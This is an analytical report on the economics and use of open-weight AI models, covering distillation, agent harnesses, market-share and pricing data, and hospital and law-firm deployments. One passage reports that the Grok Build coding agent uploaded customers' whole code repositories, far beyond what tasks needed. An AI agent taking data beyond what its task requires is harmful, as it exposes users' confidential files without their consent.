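Distillation trains a small model, called the student, to imitate a large one, called the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the next word in a legal document a 70% chance of being "liable", 25% "responsible" and 5% "guilty". Ordinary training on the document uses only the word that came next. Distillation trains the student to match all three probabilities, so it also learns that "responsible" was a reasonable alternative.

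A cheaper form of distillation fine-tunes the student on text the teacher has written, as Vicuna's makers did with ChatGPT conversations. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this method. The student can copy the teacher's style without acquiring its competence, which is a reason for caution about Vicuna's apparent closeness to ChatGPT. The student also learns only from the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

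On-policy distillation deals with the second weakness. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token, given what the student has written so far. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lowers it for the others. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer.

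Alibaba reported that distillation took about a tenth of the processor time of reinforcement learning for its Qwen3 models and gave better results, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, gives 1,800 processor-hours for distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning. At $2.50 an hour, distillation would cost $4,500 and reinforcement learning $44,800. Neither figure includes the cost of training the teacher model.

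Song and Zheng describe experiments in which improving the teacher model at first helped a student model of fixed size and training budget, but improving the teacher further made the student worse. A small firm may therefore do better with a mid-sized teacher, which is also cheaper to run.

Distillation is most useful to firms that can also get the teacher model's weights, because they can then read its probabilities directly. Closed services usually return text and at most a few probabilities. OpenAI's terms also forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

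### Agent software and Grok Build

An agent is a model that works in a loop until a task is finished. At each step, the model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and ordinary software performs the action and returns the result. Developers call this software a harness. It controls what information the model receives, which tools it can use and when a person must approve an action.

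SpaceXAI published the harness of its coding agent, Grok Build, on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), the release contains the agent loop, the tools for reading, editing and searching code, the terminal interface and the system for adding extensions. It contains no weights, but a firm can compile the program and connect it to a model running on its own machines. Willison counted 844,530 lines of code (*xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, 2026).

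The release came after a security researcher found that Grok Build was uploading customers' entire code repositories to the company's storage. In one test it sent 5.1 GB for a task that needed 192 KB, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company stopped the uploads and promised to delete the data. Willison presumes that it published the code to regain users' trust. He found remnants of the upload feature in the code, but they were apparently disabled. A firm with confidential files could check the code in the same way before installing the program.

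A harness like this may well be worth more to a small firm than an old model. A retired model's weights don't become more capable after release, but a firm can connect a harness to the best model it can get now and to a better one later. A firm that rents the model needs no graphics processor. The code also contains working solutions to practical problems, such as editing a long file reliably. SpaceXAI itself adapted tools from two other open harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the independent OpenCode. An insurer could keep the loop and the permission system and replace the coding tools with ones that look up policies and claims.

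Addy Osmani, who co-chairs an AI conference for the publisher O'Reilly, has seen this preference among developers. He told O'Reilly that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights," but that they constantly rewrite their harnesses. This is one engineer's impression of professional developers, and it doesn't measure how much their products improve.

There are limits to how much Grok Build's release helps small firms. SpaceXAI accepts no bug reports or code contributions through the public repository (Vaughan, 2026, *Grok Build Goes Open Source*), so a firm that fixes something has to maintain its own version. The code from July may also no longer match the product, because Grok Build's terminal tool now runs on Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Firms could already choose from Codex, OpenCode and other free harnesses before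 the release.

Price can also cancel the advantage. AI companies sell cheap subscriptions for use inside their own harnesses. Using the same models through an API with an open harness costs several times more, according to Tan and colleagues. An open harness therefore makes the most financial sense with an open-weight model.

### Weights alone and the full recipe

A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its Olmo models and the Swiss public consortium behind Apertus, publish nearly everything. Their releases include the weights, the training code, the data (or the means to rebuild it) and copies of the model saved partway through training.

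Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for a benchmark's questions to check whether a high score reflects memorisation or ability. A firm that wants to add specialist knowledge can start from a partly trained copy of the model, or mix some of the original data into its own so that the model forgets less of what it could already do. A firm that has only the weights can still continue the training, as Cursor did with Kimi, but it has to guess what the earlier data contained.

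The table estimates the cost of repeating the whole recipe, using the formula and assumptions from the LoRA example. It excludes salaries, data preparation and failed runs.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment with training data | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | about $2,700 |
| Small general model | 7 billion | 6 trillion | about $590,000 |
| A model the size of the largest Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about $14.7 million |

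A small firm with a machine-learning engineer could afford the first, and a well-funded start-up could afford the second. The third is a project for a large company or a public body.

Published experiments are free to read, and even developers who withhold their data sometimes publish useful results. *DeepSeekMath* reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model became better at mathematics when it was trained on code first. Training the same model on 150 billion tokens from scientific papers produced no notable improvement. Other developers can skip that experiment, though DeepSeek's researchers warned that larger models might behave differently.

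Most small firms will never train a model. They gain from published techniques when an inference provider uses them and lowers its prices. If software with better memory management triples the number of requests a server can handle, the cost per request falls by about two thirds. The provider will struggle to keep that saving as profit, because its competitors can install the same software.

### Do large rivals gain most?

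Tan and colleagues argue that free tools and techniques often benefit large companies, including those that keep their own models closed. Training requires thousands of processors, and the records of how people use a model, which help developers improve it, mostly stay inside each company.

GRPO's history partly supports them. By mid-2025, less than eighteen months after DeepSeek's paper, ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax had all published related methods of their own. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DAPO, which ByteDance developed with Tsinghua University, matched or beat earlier results on a mathematics competition with half the training steps. Hugging Face reports that Nvidia uses on-policy distillation with more than ten specialist teachers for its flagship model.

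Smaller teams use the methods too. *MechVQA* (2026) compares GRPO and two of its successors for training a model to read mechanical drawings. *SignalReasoner* (2026) applies the same family of methods to the mathematics of wireless signals, with a model of only 3 billion parameters. Both are research projects, so they show that specialists can use the techniques but not that firms are selling the results. The equipment needed is also becoming more accessible. In July 2026, the research group LMSYS added on-policy distillation to a free training program and tested it on a single machine with eight processors (*OPD Support in Miles*, 2026).

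The evidence on vLLM is broad but shows little about who benefits. Luu reports more than 5.6 million installations a month, but one company's automated systems can install a program thousands of times. Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's creators, says in a statement published by StorageNewsletter (2026) that users range from frontier laboratories to start-ups, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. The best-documented users are large. LinkedIn, for example, runs more than 50 AI features on vLLM across thousands of machines, according to Rubinlake's *vLLM*.

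Large companies almost certainly save more money in total, because they process more requests. A small firm can still cut its cost per request by a similar proportion if it keeps its server busy. This makes its product cheaper to run but doesn't help it catch up with a rival that has made the same saving.

The techniques also differ in what a firm must already have. Installing vLLM takes one command on a suitable machine. GRPO needs a set of problems and a reliable way to score the answers. LoRA can reduce the memory needed for training, but the firm must still supply the problems and the scoring method. In a specialised industry, a small firm may have these when a large AI company does not. For example, an insurer with ten years of settled claims could score a model's assessments against the real outcomes.

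## Who uses open-weight models, and who keeps the gains?

Open-weight models now process most of the text on two large services for software developers, but most of what companies spend on AI models still goes to closed ones. Customers who switch to open-weight models pay much less per token. It is harder to tell how many of those customers are small firms, because most published figures are for developers, tokens or dollars, and few are broken down by company size.

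### What developers use

In a 2026 survey Mozilla ran with SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These three groups add up to 100%, so the survey appears to exclude developers who use no AI models. The 79% also covers everything from weekend experiments to products with thousands of customers. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has an interest in a high figure.

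Mozilla also used answers from 954 professional developers to break down the 12-point gap between open and closed models in reaching production by company size. Closed models reached production more often in larger companies than in smaller ones, but open models did not show the same increase. If that pattern is right, open models trail closed ones least in small firms, but only because small firms also struggle to finish products built on closed models.

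The obstacles that 1,411 developers named only partly fit Mozilla's view that poor tooling explains the gap:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment and hosting | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Comparing models | 18% |
| Fine-tuning | 18% |
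| Fitting the model into existing systems | 18% |
| Poor documentation | 17% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major obstacle | 12% |

Computing cost is the most common complaint. It is a budget problem, and probably a worse one for a firm that can't keep a server busy. Developers who had given up on open models named cost about as often as those who still used them, but they complained more about operations, which supports Mozilla's view. An inference provider can take over the hosting, but the firm still has to check security and connect the model to its own software. Few developers complained about performance, although those who need the best results may have chosen closed models from the start.

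### Tokens and spending

Traffic records show how heavily people use each model. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, and OpenRouter both sell a single API through which software can reach many companies' models. On Vercel's service, open-weight models went from a small minority of tokens to a majority in eight months:

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
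| December 2025 | 7% | not given |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

Gillin gives the December figure. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives the April and June figures, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives the July figures. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports the August figures and calculates that a closed token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open one. The token share had passed 70% by mid-October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

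Vercel's method probably understates the open share. Its token and spending figures count only four Chinese companies that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (which Vercel lists as Z.ai). They leave out models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The spending figures are also estimates, because Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, whatever the customer paid.

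OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

Token counts exaggerate how much work open models do, because agents use so many tokens. In November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made 21% of its requests. An agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the same text can count dozens of times. In October, the average agent request contained about 86,200 tokens and the average human request about 3,500.

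Suppose a firm uses an open model for one repair job, which takes 20 agent requests and about 1.72 million tokens, and a closed model for 100 ordinary questions, which take 350,000 tokens in total. The open model would account for 83% of the firm's token use, though it did only one of the 101 tasks.

### Why another count puts three companies far ahead

In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), Anthropic has 55% of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, a total of 95%. Open models have 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. The claim that three providers hold about 88% of US enterprise API use is out of date, and seems to come from the venture capital firm's figures for 2025, which measured spending rather than use. Those figures gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

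These numbers look incompatible with Vercel's, but the implied prices are similar. If 19% of usage costs 4% of the money, closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per unit of use, against 7.8 times on Vercel. The sources disagree mainly about volume, and they count different customers:

| Source | What it counts | Open-weight share | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla and SlashData, 2026 | Developers who use AI models | 79% use them | Campaigns for open source |
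| Vercel, August 2026 | Traffic through its own service | 56% of tokens, 14% of spending | Sells access to many models |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Traffic through its own service | 78% of tokens, just over a quarter of spending | Sells access to many models |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Companies' usage and API spending | 19% of usage, 4% of spending | Invests in Anthropic and OpenRouter |

People who sign up with Vercel or OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. On Vercel, it takes a change to one line of code. Their traffic also excludes large companies' direct contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI, so Menlo's figures are probably closer to the habits of big corporate buyers. But Menlo's figures for API spending may miss companies that run models on their own servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen, because those companies pay for machines instead of an API.

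### How much could switching save?

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated that companies could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better. They combined OpenRouter's daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025 with scores on four benchmarks. Three tested graduate-level science, general knowledge and programming, and the fourth was based on people's votes in blind comparisons.

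In that period, open models handled about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. (The Open Source Initiative's figures of 20% and 4% nearly match these, so they probably describe the summer of 2025 rather than the present.) A million tokens cost an average of $0.23 on open models and $1.86 on closed ones. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on the science test. The time an open model took to match the best closed score fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

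After accounting for price and quality, Nagle and Yue found that people used open models 63% to 88% less than closed ones. In versions of the analysis that let the effect of quality differ between open and closed models, the result pointed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

They then simulated a switch:

1. For each closed model in each week from June to August, they looked for open models that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
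2. If there were several, they chose the best-scoring, the cheapest or the best value for money, and ran the calculation separately for each rule.
3. They moved all of the closed model's tokens to the chosen open model.
4. They calculated the saving with the formula below and added up the results.

**saving = tokens moved × (closed price − open price)**

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67% on the science test, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 75%. A firm that moved a billion tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen would have saved $1,820 and, by that test, got better answers.

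Depending on the benchmark and the rule, the switch cut OpenRouter's total bill by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue applied the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for model use in 2025 to get the $24.8 billion. Their other estimates of the market's size raise the top of the range to $48.3 billion.

Several assumptions behind the headline figure are weak. OpenRouter had at most about 1% of the market, and Nagle and Yue call it "a very strong assumption" that its customers were typical. They argue that the bias makes their estimate too low, since OpenRouter attracts people who are willing to switch. Their estimate of the market's size is a bigger problem. They reached $35.1 billion by projecting rapid growth from a Menlo Ventures estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year. Menlo's later figure for all corporate spending on deploying AI in 2025, including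 applications, was $33 billion. The definitions may differ, but spending on model APIs alone should have been well below that.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of switching. A firm may have to rewrite its prompts, retest its product and find a supplier that accepts legal responsibility when something goes wrong. Some of the saving does not depend on open models, because some closed models in the sample were old and expensive, and their users could have moved to newer, cheaper closed ones.

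Nagle and Yue describe the unclaimed saving as the implicit value customers put on things that prices and benchmarks don't capture, such as reliability, familiarity and trust. They avoid calling the customers irrational, though some of the saving may also reflect mistakes. They met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects and promotes the result as "billions of dollars of possible savings" in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

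The paper also estimates the value that open models were already delivering, though this figure has had less attention. If open models had disappeared in 2025 and their users had switched to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, those users would have paid an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion. That is at most a twentieth of the hypothetical saving.

Customers have since moved in the direction the paper recommended. OpenRouter's average price fell from $0.88 per million tokens in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. According to OpenRouter's breakdown, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), 28% of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% came from reusing stored input, which costs less than processing it again. But the same customers still spend most of their money on closed models, although switching is easy, so the closed models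 were probably worth the higher price for the work they kept there.

### Are small firms getting the savings?

Little published evidence separates firms with fewer than 250 staff from larger ones, and the best-documented users, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, are large. DoorDash counted 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it $5,000 or more to deploy. That comes to at least $125,000, and few small firms could afford to try so many.

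At Nagle and Yue's average prices, moving from a closed model to an open one saves $1.63 per million tokens, or 87%, so the total saved grows with volume. The small firm in the earlier cost example, which uses 30 million tokens a month, would save roughly $49 a month, less than the cost of one hour of a $12,000-a-month engineer's time. Airbnb, at the 15 billion tokens a month assumed earlier for its support cases, would save about $24,000 a month, enough to pay someone to manage the change.

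How much token prices matter to a firm depends more on how heavily its product relies on a model than on how many staff it has. A ten-person start-up whose agent does 500 jobs a day, each taking 20 requests of average length, uses about 26 billion tokens a month, which is more than the assumed figure for Airbnb's support desk. The price of those tokens can decide whether the start-up makes money, as it did for the legal AI company Harvey. A dental practice or machine shop that asks a few hundred questions a day won't notice much difference.

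Vercel found that the average price per token among its customers fell 13.6% in July, but the median team's cost per token fell only 2.9%. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more, often because they had moved from cheap models to better ones. In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, but these models handled well over a quarter of all tokens. Vercel counts the customers more broadly than the tokens, so the true concentration is probably greater. A minority of heavy users therefore seems to account for much of the shift to open-weight models, though they need not be large companies.

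Menlo Ventures finds that, among AI products built on any kind of model, companies founded around AI make 96% of sales in coding, but established software companies make 91% in IT and 68% in human resources, and are gaining share in both. These figures suggest that access to a good model isn't enough to win customers from a supplier that already runs their systems.

### Can an open model lower the price of a closed one?

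A firm can benefit from open models without using them, if their existence forces closed developers to charge less. Suppose a closed model is worth $10 per million tokens to a firm, while an open model costs $1 and is worth $7 because it makes more mistakes. Switching to the open model would leave the firm $6 ahead, so the closed developer can charge no more than $4 if it is to match that gain. Without the open model, the developer could charge up to $10, so the firm pays $6 less while still using the closed model.

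The effect disappears when the open model can't do the job. If its answers are worth only $1 to the firm, the firm gains nothing by switching, and the closed developer can keep charging $10. A developer can also protect its most expensive model by selling a small, cheap one to customers who might leave.

Vercel's data fits this pattern. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% in July because 85% of its additional volume went to GPT-5 Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model. But Vercel found that closed frontier models became about 12% more expensive per token in June, while open models were gaining share fast. In July, the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from all other developers, up from 3.4 times in June, partly because Claude Fable 5 had returned to the market.

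Vercel also calculated that if customers had kept June's mix of models in July, the average price would hardly have changed. The whole 13.6% fall came from customers switching models, not from price cuts. The average price fell another 23.2% in August, when the open share jumped again (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Vercel concludes that price competition is happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it".

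Customers weigh open models against closed ones. According to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of one marketplace rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities. Open models can put pressure on closed models' prices only if customers respond in this way. But customers elsewhere may respond less than those on marketplaces like OpenRouter, where, as Lisk (2026) points out, developers can compare prices directly and switch with little technical effort. Nagle and Yue think that cheap open models probably hold closed models' prices down, but they don't test this.

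Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Better chips, better serving software and competition between closed developers all contributed, and nobody can observe what prices would have been without open models. Firms that use small closed models have probably gained something from open competition, but there is little sign yet that firms that need the very best model have.

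The price of open models can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price by between 2.3 and 4.6 times. The best open models are also no longer extremely cheap. In Mozilla's comparison, the leading one cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. But anyone may run DeepSeek's published weights and sell access, so its customers can look for a cheaper provider of the same model, whereas customers of a closed developer that raises its price have to pay more or change models.

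### What bond markets made of open releases

Björkegren looked for the effect of open models in the market for long-term government debt. A bond's yield is the annual return investors earn for lending. In economic theory, yields should rise when people expect either to be much richer in future or to face a catastrophe, because both give them less reason to save. An earlier study of mostly closed models had found that US yields fell around new releases, which was a puzzle for anyone who expected AI to speed up growth.

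Björkegren extended the test to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. A change of 0.1 percentage points is $1,000 a year in interest on a $1 million loan.

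The result might mean that investors expect open models to spread growth more widely, or that they expect more companies to borrow money to build their own systems, which would push yields up whether or not the investments paid off. Björkegren considers both explanations without choosing between them. The licence predicted the movement in yields better than the model's performance did, and among open models it made little difference whether the developer was Chinese.

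The statistics are fragile. Each window lasts 31 trading days, so the 47 releases make 1,457 window-days, about twice the number of trading days in the period, and many days fall in the windows of several releases. Björkegren uses a regression that estimates the overlapping effects together and subtracts the general trend. In some versions of the regression, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from that trend, but the difference between open and closed releases is more robust. The method also assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that affects bonds.

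Share prices would be more direct evidence about who keeps the gains. Björkegren found hints that American technology companies closely tied to AI had lower returns around open releases, particularly in 2023 and 2024, but the data were too noisy for a firm conclusion. Neither result is specific to small firms.

### Inference providers, cloud companies and chip makers

When a customer pays for an open-weight model, the money goes to whoever runs it. That can be the developer, as with DeepSeek's own service, or an independent inference provider. Nagle and Yue counted 16 providers of DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, so they did not compete on price. Open models with more providers tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

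Competition makes it hard for inference providers to keep much profit. OpenRouter had 131 providers in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. They sell the same models and often use the same free software, so customers can compare them on price and speed. The investment firm Activant Capital describes every layer of the business as "commoditizing fast". Customers seem to get most of the benefit from this part of the industry.

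Richer companies have bought both the main marketplace for open models, OpenRouter, and the main library of them, Hugging Face. OpenRouter added a 5.5% fee to customers' credit purchases in late 2025, and the payments company Stripe bought it in August 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion, according to Gillin. Nvidia bought Hugging Face two weeks later.

Cloud companies and chip makers get paid whichever model a customer chooses, because every model needs computing hardware to run. Economists call chips a complement of models because when models get cheaper, people use them more and need more chips. On OpenRouter, the average price fell 84% between January and November 2026, but paid tokens grew 52-fold, so total spending still rose 8.4-fold. Demand for computing must also have grown a great deal, though by less than the number of tokens, because stored input takes little processing. Closed models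 need chips too, so these figures don't prove that Nvidia earns more from open ones.

Menlo Ventures estimates that closed frontier laboratories received 69% of corporate spending on deploying AI in 2026, up from 50%. Part of the gain came from products that compete with those of their own customers. Sales of the laboratories' coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while sales of other companies' coding products grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. These figures imply that the laboratories' share of the coding market rose from about 22% to 71%.

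### Does openness leave power where it was?

In a well-known 2023 paper, *Open (For Business)*, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that publishing a model doesn't distribute the things needed to make and run one: computing power, data, skilled labour and the software frameworks that developers build with. A few companies control most of these. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the best-known frameworks, and work that outsiders build on them fits easily into those companies' own products. Widder and colleagues accept that openness can make a system easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but they also accuse large companies of using the language of openness to resist regulation.

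Later events support much of this. Three companies' share of corporate API spending rose from 88% to 95% while the use of open models also rose. A start-up that downloads free weights still rents processors, often from a company that sells competing AI products. Much of the most successful open development has come from well-resourced firms such as Alibaba, which is also a cloud company.

The main reply is that concentration among the companies that make models doesn't prevent gains for those that use them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) weighs the power of leading firms against the opportunities for users. Both can grow together. A hospital software company can benefit from an 87% lower price without owning a data centre. It also gains some bargaining power, because it can take the same weights to another provider.

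There is some evidence that open models can also threaten the leaders' revenue. On Vercel's service, the four largest frontier laboratories received at least 93% of spending for seven months, but their share fell to 89% in July 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 accounted for all the increase in open-weight spending. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these two models as for DeepSeek's, so low prices alone don't explain their success. If this shift continues, some spending will move to other laboratories, though the industry won't necessarily become less concentrated.

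Use of open-weight models is also concentrated among a few developers. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and their models account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技. Small firms can switch easily among the providers that run these models, but they depend on a handful of companies to publish the next ones.

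## How well do open-weight models serve specialised industries?

Besides price, hospitals, law firms and banks may want a model's weights because they often hold records that must stay on the premises, use specialist vocabulary, and have to show that a system works before they rely on it. On narrow tasks, such as finding the main terms of a contract, an adapted open-weight model can perform nearly as well as the best closed models. Closed models are usually still ahead on broader professional work, and a new general model can wipe out the benefit of specialised training.

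### Which needs require weights?

Surtani (2025), head of open source at the payments company Block, argues in *GPT-5 is getting all the buzz* that closed models require a business to hand over its data, while open ones can run on its own premises. He is right about where the data goes, but many businesses may lawfully send data to a supplier that accepts the right conditions. According to Mozilla, closed services by default include an outside audit of security controls (SOC 2), compliance with the US health privacy law (HIPAA), and a promise to keep no customer data. A firm that runs its own model has to arrange its own audits.

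| Need | What a closed service can offer | When a firm needs weights |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | A contract that forbids storage, with audits | When the data may not leave the firm's network |
| Specialist vocabulary | Retrieval, instructions and sometimes fine-tuning | When the service doesn't allow enough retraining |
| A validated, unchanging version | A dated version, until the developer retires it | When the same version must run for years |
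| A small market | A general model that happens to cover the field | When no general model does |
| Work without a connection | Nothing | Always |

A hospital with a closed network needs a copy of a model on its own machines. A developer that keeps its weights private could install one there under contract. If the weights are public, the hospital can install the model without negotiating with the developer, and can also modify it.

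Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and also publishes MedGemma, a family of open-weight medical models. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) recommends MedGemma over Gemini to developers who need a frozen version, local or offline use, lower running costs or full control over adaptation. Most of these reasons match the table, and Google gives them even though it has an interest in selling Gemini.

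### Medicine

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan keeps patient data inside a closed network, so its staff cannot use outside APIs with it. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the hospital has run since 14 September 2026, which uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors.

The developers tested the model with 180 questions about hospital documents. Without the documents, the model answered 10.7% correctly. When software gave it the ten best passages from a single search, it answered 81.3% correctly, and when it could search and read the documents itself, 97.2%. Most of the difference came from questions that required filtering or counting, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.8%. The developers wrote the questions themselves and have not yet measured the effect on staff or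 their work.

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 radiologists at University Hospital Bonn used DeepSeek-R1 for a week in July 2025. They saw no critical errors in six of the ten tasks, including translating reports and correcting their language. But 3 of the 16 radiologists who used it to draft a conclusion from the findings saw at least one error that could have harmed a patient if nobody had caught it.

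The Bonn system is now an official service at a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. Although the model runs locally, the hospital still needed approval from its board, data protection officer, information security officer, works council and compliance department. Staff must also take a course before they can log in.

Both hospitals are large. A small clinic could hardly justify renting eight H200 processors, which would cost about $23,400 a month at $4 an hour each. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on 207 published radiology cases. Each model read the patient's history and a description of the images, then chose a diagnosis from a list. Fine-tuning raised Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B from 84.1% to 87.9%, compared with 89.4% for GPT-5.1 and 91.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap to GPT-5.1 is three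 cases, too few to show a real difference. The task was easier than a radiologist's job, because someone had already interpreted the images and the right answer was on the list.

The South Korean internet company NAVER ran a broader comparison. It adapted Google's Gemma 4 31B into KMed-31B for hospitals that need a local model. The scores below, from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), are for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

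| Test | Gemma 4 31B | KMed-31B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult health conversations | 23.8 | 51.5 | 42.3 |
| Requests from clinicians | 42.0 | 59.2 | 69.2 |
| Difficult medical exam questions | 58.6 | 58.6 | 62.3 |
| Published clinical cases | 78.0 | 77.9 | 88.9 |
| Specialist board exams | 79.5 | 79.8 | 85.1 |

NAVER's training made the model much better at conversation but hardly changed its scores on exams and cases. The training examples showed the model how to ask for missing information and question a mistaken premise. In a separate breakdown of the scores, the largest gains were in completeness and awareness of context.

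KMed-31B beat Claude on difficult conversations, but the scores may overstate its advantage. Another model graded both conversation tests against checklists. Longer answers tend to satisfy more checklist items, and the scores aren't corrected for length. NAVER had also trained KMed-31B with the same kind of checklist scoring. These factors are less likely to explain the 11-point gap on clinical cases.

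For some users, a lower price will make up for a somewhat lower score. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models, none described as adapted, on decisions about cancer treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and cost $20.68 to test, while Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 and cost $3.73. Most of the open models were also more cautious and made fewer of the worst errors. Closed models did better in two narrower studies. Lanter, Meisterhans and colleagues found in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* that closed models were better at answering patients' questions after orthopaedic surgery. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, GPT-5.3 Chat beat the open-weight language models at recognising when a radiology report rules something out.

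### Law

Law firms often cannot send clients' documents to an outside service. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) presents a model for them that runs on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The model starts from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and adds a search system covering more than 8,000 Japanese laws and about 31,000 summaries of court decisions. Shin is affiliated with X-Law, the company that offers the model as a free web service.

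XLaw-JP-27B passed the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam in three successive years, scoring 129, 120 and 130 out of 175 against pass marks of 93, 81 and 99. Human candidates averaged 118 in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 on the 2024 paper and 171 on the 2026 one. The gap was also wide in contract review, where XLaw-JP-27B covered 24% of the points on a checklist and Claude 47.5%.

Shin found that searching the law added 17 to 25 points per exam, generating four answers and taking the most common one added 10 to 15, and fine-tuning added 3 to 12. With the same search and voting, the untuned Qwen model passed both exams, scoring 123 in 2024 and 118 in 2026. It also scored the same as the specialised model on contract review. A law firm could therefore get most of the benefit without training a model.

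Fine-tuning can even make a model worse. Shin fine-tuned a model on 15,000 artificial examples with short answers, and it learned to stop reasoning through the question.

Fine-tuning may help more on a narrower task. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested Olava Extract, a model that their employer, Onit, trained to pull 26 kinds of information out of contracts, such as the parties, the governing law and the notice period. On 24 contracts labelled by lawyers, it scored 0.842 on F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.820.

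Lincoln and colleagues gave the closed models no worked examples, while Olava Extract had been trained on 89,517 labels generated by a frontier model. They did not test whether the small difference could be due to chance. Onit also doesn't name the model it started from, so the result supports specialised models that a firm runs itself, but supports open weights only indirectly.

Olava Extract's reported cost is $0.018 per contract, against $0.149 to $0.456 for the closed models. That figure matches the price of one processor, but Olava Extract ran on two. Counting both brings the cost to about $0.036, a quarter of the lowest closed-model price. The saving also depends on processing many contracts at once. When contracts are processed one at a time, with both processors counted, each costs about $0.29, which is more than four of the five closed models charge.

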